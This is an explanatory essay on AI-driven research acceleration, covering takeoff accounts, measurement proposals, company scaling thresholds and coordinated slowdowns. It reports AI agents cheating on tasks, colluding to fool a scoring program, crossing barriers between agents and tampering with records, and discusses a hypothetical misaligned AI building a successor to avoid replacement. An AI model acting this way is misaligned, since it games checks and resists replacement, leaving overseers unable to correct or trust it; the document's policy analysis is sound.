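Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and that they then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting it.

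The agents were not training a successor, so none of this was self-improvement. Their efforts to trick the scorer suggest that they were pursuing a better score rather than lasting power. In that respect, the incident is closer to Christiano's worry about measurable targets than to Yudkowsky's scenario of an escaping machine.

It does bear on whether people could control an automated laboratory, which would also consist of many agents pursuing scores. Its managers would rely on barriers between agents and on accurate records. In July, current models got past such barriers and tried to tamper with the records. If a company later trained a new model on harmless-looking work by such agents, the chess experiment suggests that the new model might pick up their tendency to cheat.

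According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the kind of behaviour seen in the incident and whether a developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If AI progress were ten times as fast, the field would advance as much during a three-month investigation as it now does in two and a half years.

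Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suggests it might be the last. The description seems fair, but the incident cannot confirm that there will be no more warning shots, because that depends on whether later systems also make mistakes that get them caught.

### Reasoning that people cannot follow

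"Thinking" models write out their reasoning, which people or other AI systems can check for signs of cheating. This works only if the written steps reflect what produces the answer and readers can follow them. Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's September 2026 safety report on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

A decline over a few generations does not prove a lasting trend, or that self-improvement is to blame, since people still directed the development of these models. But it is the opposite of what a company would want before handing more of its research to AI, because the less people do themselves, the more they depend on being able to see what the AI is doing. Developers might have to accept a weaker model in exchange for readable reasoning, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

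### Can safety research keep up?

There is some evidence that AI could also speed up safety research. Anthropic's agents beat two human researchers on the problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is central to control. The agents used roughly ten times as many hours as two people work in a week, and cost about $22 an hour in computing. They didn't have to be better than people hour for hour, because a company can buy far more of their hours.

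The researchers could score every attempt in this experiment because they knew the correct answers, which is not true of most safety problems. For example, nobody has an answer key for whether a model is hiding its aims. If agents optimise a flawed measure of honesty, they may produce models that score well on it but are no more honest, and faster research would then give people false confidence sooner.

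People who rely on AI for safety research also need some reason to believe that it is not misaligned, which is part of what the research is supposed to establish. They can reduce this problem by checking results themselves or by using older, better-understood models as supervisors. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably for oversight.

Anthropic does not claim to know what would happen if models built their successors. It says the models might solve alignment problems that people have failed to solve, or might be wise enough to stop if they could not. Rare faults might instead compound. Anthropic also says people may not manage to build the tools needed to tell which was happening.

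### Would an AI want a successor?

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a misaligned AI might hold back from improving itself because it would face its own alignment problem. People have reason to fear building something more capable than themselves if they cannot be sure of its aims. If alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, an AI that cares about its own aims would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor.

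This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that every ambitious AI would rush to improve itself. It is strongest when the AI is secure and has plenty of time, and weaker when the AI expects its developers to replace it soon. Suppose such an AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a successor it designs would share its aims, but only a 5 per cent chance that a model designed by people would. It would do better to design the successor, even though the successor probably wouldn't share its aims.

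The AI may also know things that its developers do not. It could study its own parameters, run many copies of itself as test subjects, or stick to improvements that seem unlikely to affect its aims, such as faster code. An AI without strong aims might build the successor because the company told it to. Salib's argument is about what an AI would choose, so it gives little reassurance when people make the choice or when traits change by accident.

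Developers can also choose to slow down. A company whose research had become ten times as fast could spend half its capacity on safety and still advance at roughly five times today's pace, if progress rose in proportion to the capacity used. Competition makes this harder, because a company two months ahead that halved its speed would lose its lead in four months if its rival kept to the original speed. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that one company stopping alone would mostly change who was in the lead.

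## Warning signs and remedies under each account

Whether AI companies should slow down together depends partly on which account of the danger is right, and the same condition can look different under each. For example, close competition makes a takeover by a single AI system less likely, but it also pushes every company to replace its staff with AI sooner.

| | Sudden explosion | Automated company | Gradual loss of influence | No runaway |
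|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days to months | About a year, perhaps ten weeks to five years | Years to decades | Decades |
| Who loses control to whom | Everyone, to one AI system | A company and its government, to the company's AI workforce | Most people, to institutions that AI runs or to their owners | Some people, mainly to others who use AI |
| First visible sign | Possibly none | Faster research inside the company, before the public sees better products | Human work brings in a falling share of income and tax | Better models change most industries slowly |
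| What would count against the account | AI surpasses human researchers, but progress stays steady and no company pulls far ahead | Full automation of AI research brings no large acceleration | Governments still respond to voters after wages stop funding them | AI keeps speeding up its own progress without extra staff or chips, and the rest of the economy soon follows |
| Preferred remedy | Solve alignment before building anything more capable | Outside monitoring and the ability to slow down | Limits on what people hand over to AI, and a secure share of income and power | Resilience, and rules for particular uses |

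### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The accounts differ most on how early governments must act. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to set up because it needs a new law, trained inspectors and equipment in data centres. If the takeoff lasts nine months, as in *AI 2027*, work on the safeguard must start more than two years before the takeoff. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, governments can wait for clear signs of harm and will probably write better rules as a result. Under the gradual account, governments also have years, but they need to act while citizens still have the bargaining power to make demands.

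A sudden intelligence explosion may give no usable warning if the system makes a treacherous turn. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument therefore has to act without waiting for proof. The lack of warning also makes the argument hard to test.

A remedy for one danger can make another worse. Keeping the strongest models inside a few guarded companies would make an intelligence explosion easier to watch for, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that such restrictions concentrate power and leave society less resilient. Chan and colleagues want governments to bring AI safely into policymaking so that officials can react faster. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence through this kind of dependence on AI. A finance ministry could use AI for speed and still have its staff draft a budget without it once a year, though such practice costs money and is easy to cancel.

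### What companies could measure

The most important unknown is how much each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort. On the rough calculation described earlier, the loop sustains itself at about 15 per cent a point, and recent models have averaged about 9. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial.

A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their output. A 15 per cent difference would be hard to detect because research projects vary so much. If a project's output typically differs from the average by half, the company would need about 175 projects in each group, by a standard statistical calculation. Fewer than ten in each group would be enough if the models were four points apart, because four gains of 15 per cent compound to 75 per cent. But that trial would measure the average gain over the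 four points, and what happens next depends on the gain from the latest point.

Companies could also publish how much computation they need to reach a fixed level of capability. Outside estimates of algorithmic efficiency have become less certain since 2024, because companies reveal little about the computation behind newer models. Cunningham and colleagues want figures for both small and large training runs, because efficiency has improved at different rates in each.

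Spending on people, experiments and AI labour shows how much effort went into that progress. In one year, a hypothetical company doubles its staff, triples its experimental compute, increases its AI labour tenfold and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Staff take 30 per cent of its research budget, and experiments and AI labour share the rest. The table assumes that one more point on the index is equivalent to having 30 per cent more AI researchers, the top of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

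| | AI labour is 5% of spending | AI labour is 20% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research effort | 2.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Strength of the loop (self-sustaining above 1) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With the larger share, *r* looks worse because more effort produced the same progress. But the loop is more than three times as strong because better models improve a larger part of the work. To do this calculation for a real company, outsiders need to know its spending shares. The method also assumes steady growth, so it is least reliable when AI labour is growing fastest.

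Generation time is easier to record. A company could note when it starts using each model for research and when a successor that the model helped build replaces it. A fall from six months to one month would be a warning even if the gains were no larger than before, because people would have much less time to examine each new model.

Chan and colleagues want companies to send standardised reports on these matters to governments and outside auditors. They say existing rules either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or do not specify what companies must report. They would also require reports on how companies oversee their research systems, which important decisions those systems influence, and what has gone wrong.

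### Can anyone estimate the reproduction number?

In September 2026 Burtsev proposed his reproduction number as a way to tell a self-amplifying loop from progress that is merely fast. In full, it is:

reproduction number = (boost to research × share of the boost that reaches the next model) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The middle term matters because an AI system may produce good ideas that fail in testing or never reach a finished model. Suppose one unit of progress could make research 10 per cent more productive, while the next unit is 4 per cent harder to achieve. If half the boost reaches the next model, the number is 1.25 and gains compound, but if only 30 per cent does, the number is 0.75 and gains fade. Better testing could therefore raise a company's number above 1 without any change in the model's abilities.

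The reproduction number might pass 1 without any dramatic change. Suppose research productivity would halve each year without help from AI, and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research. In Burtsev's model, a small extra gain would then take about 14 years to double if the reproduction number was 1.1, and about 20 months if it was 2. More staff and chips can speed this up, but in each six-month cycle a gain can never multiply by more than the reproduction number.

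Nobody can yet estimate the number with confidence. Burtsev says existing data do not separate its three parts, so he chose values for his scenarios. In those scenarios, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence ranges from less than six months to almost 53 years.

A randomised trial could estimate how much AI boosts research, and careful records could show which AI-generated ideas end up in a finished model. Measuring how quickly research gets harder is more difficult, because companies keep changing their models, staff and equipment at the same time. One group could keep using an old model for comparison, but few companies would want to hold back good researchers for a year. Even a sound estimate for one company could miss a feedback loop across the whole industry.

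### Signs that people are losing influence

Tests of AI capability would not detect a gradual loss of human influence. A better measure is the share of revenue a government would lose in a general strike, which fell from 35 per cent to 2.5 per cent in the imagined democracy. Statisticians could estimate this for real countries and track the share of national income that goes to wages. A falling wage share does not prove that people have lost influence, since they might own the AI companies through their pension funds or vote for generous public services.

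Inspectors could also test whether people still make the decisions. An official who approves 2,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Inspectors could slip in recommendations they know are wrong. If officials rejected 90 out of 100 of these one year and only 40 two years later, human approval would be turning into a formality, even if the law still required it. Inspectors could also test how long a ministry can keep working with its AI switched off.

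### What the company thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated AI research. The company considers a model past it in either of these cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is twice as fast as before, or Anthropic expects it to be. The automation of research must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

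Twice as fast means two years of progress in one, measured against the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to research. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a year at that earlier pace, their combined effect was a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two ninefold gains into one year, for a total gain of 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

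METR's estimate for October 2026 is very close to the second case, with about double the earlier pace and AI as the main cause. Anthropic's published figures were slightly below double, and METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Whether the company has crossed the line could therefore depend on the choice of benchmarks and baseline. Anthropic (2026) had a similar difficulty in February, when it wrote that ruling out an older version of the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

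Crossing the threshold creates one firm duty, which applies if Anthropic removes so much from a public risk report that readers cannot judge its conclusions. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must then see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, and try unusually ambitious security projects. It describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

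According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic now promises to delay only in narrower circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It has also made commitments for cases where it is confident that other developers are following its safety recommendations.

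Anthropic makes a serious argument that if only the careful companies stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company can still pause whenever it thinks it should. But in a close race between companies that do not trust one another, crossing the threshold would mainly lead to more record-keeping and outside review.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then strengthen security. A model reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

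That promise is stronger than Anthropic's, but it applies much later, because progress has to be five times as fast rather than twice as fast. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

### Why the forecasts differ

Cunningham and colleagues cite two forecasts that seem far apart. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR asked for the probability that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

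METR's forecast question was about the speed of progress, while Clark's prediction is about what AI can do unaided. An AI system might build its successor no faster than people would, and progress might triple because companies bought far more chips while people still ran the research. Tripling is also a demanding test, because if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 729-fold in a year.

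METR combined the answers of many people, while Clark made his prediction alone, nine months later, after coding agents had improved considerably. He has access to evidence that others cannot see, and he has a stake in the company building the technology.

Someone could accept both figures. If there is a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its successor, and a one in three chance that progress would then triple, the chance of tripling by this route is 20 per cent. Reports of Clark's prediction also vary. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he predicted a model that fully trains its successor, which is a stronger claim than predicting that AI will be able to do so.

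### Slowing the whole industry

A July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed a coordinated slowdown by the leading companies. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, but the company says it expects to slow down only if the other leading developers verifiably do the same.

An agreement would therefore need inspectors who could detect cheating. Chan and colleagues recommend developing the detection tools before anyone signs, and giving authorities ways to pause particular research in data centres. They also suggest limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and running some tests of automated research systems on isolated networks.

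The terms of a pause matter as much as its length. If companies stopped large training runs for a year but kept improving their algorithms at the usual rate of threefold a year, they could restart with the equivalent of three times as much computing power. The next models might then be a larger jump than any before them. A pause that also covered algorithm research would avoid this but would be much harder to enforce, because small experiments need few chips.

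Slowing AI research also delays medical treatments and other benefits. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse the power to slow research at every company except the one it favours. A country that feared falling permanently behind might threaten or attack a rival's data centres. The researchers suggest sharing information about incidents, negotiating agreements and rehearsing an intelligence explosion in war games.

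### Remedies that do not depend on an explosion

Chan and colleagues urge governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer or constrain an explosion, and prepare for its effects. They suggest that independent auditors could monitor automation from inside some companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations. This would cost money and expose trade secrets, so the strictest rules might apply only to companies with the most capable research systems, and a regulator would have to decide which companies qualify.

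Their proposals for adaptation include emergency plans, better defences against engineered diseases, and AI tools that help citizens detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by the state. Much of this would be useful even if AI progress stopped. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that the difficulty is now fixing them quickly enough. This example fits Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience well, since the repairs are worthwhile however soon the next model arrives. Resilience offers much less protection against a system that people can no longer switch off.

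Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve human influence directly, by measuring it, limiting or taxing AI's growing share of the economy, and strengthening democratic institutions. But a tax on AI might drive companies abroad, and requiring people to approve decisions makes a government slower than its rivals. Both problems would be smaller if several countries acted together, as with a pause.

### Measures that both sides support

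In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several members of the AI Futures Project. The two sides still disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but they agreed that a secret one would be bad and that governments should watch for it. They also agreed that alignment remained unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems.

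Both sides supported more openness from AI companies, outside audits, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. These measures appeal to both partly because no one has to settle the argument first. With reliable figures from inside the companies, the AI Futures Project could learn that the loop is weaker than it expects, or Narayanan and Kapoor could learn that AI research is speeding up in a way that electricity never did.
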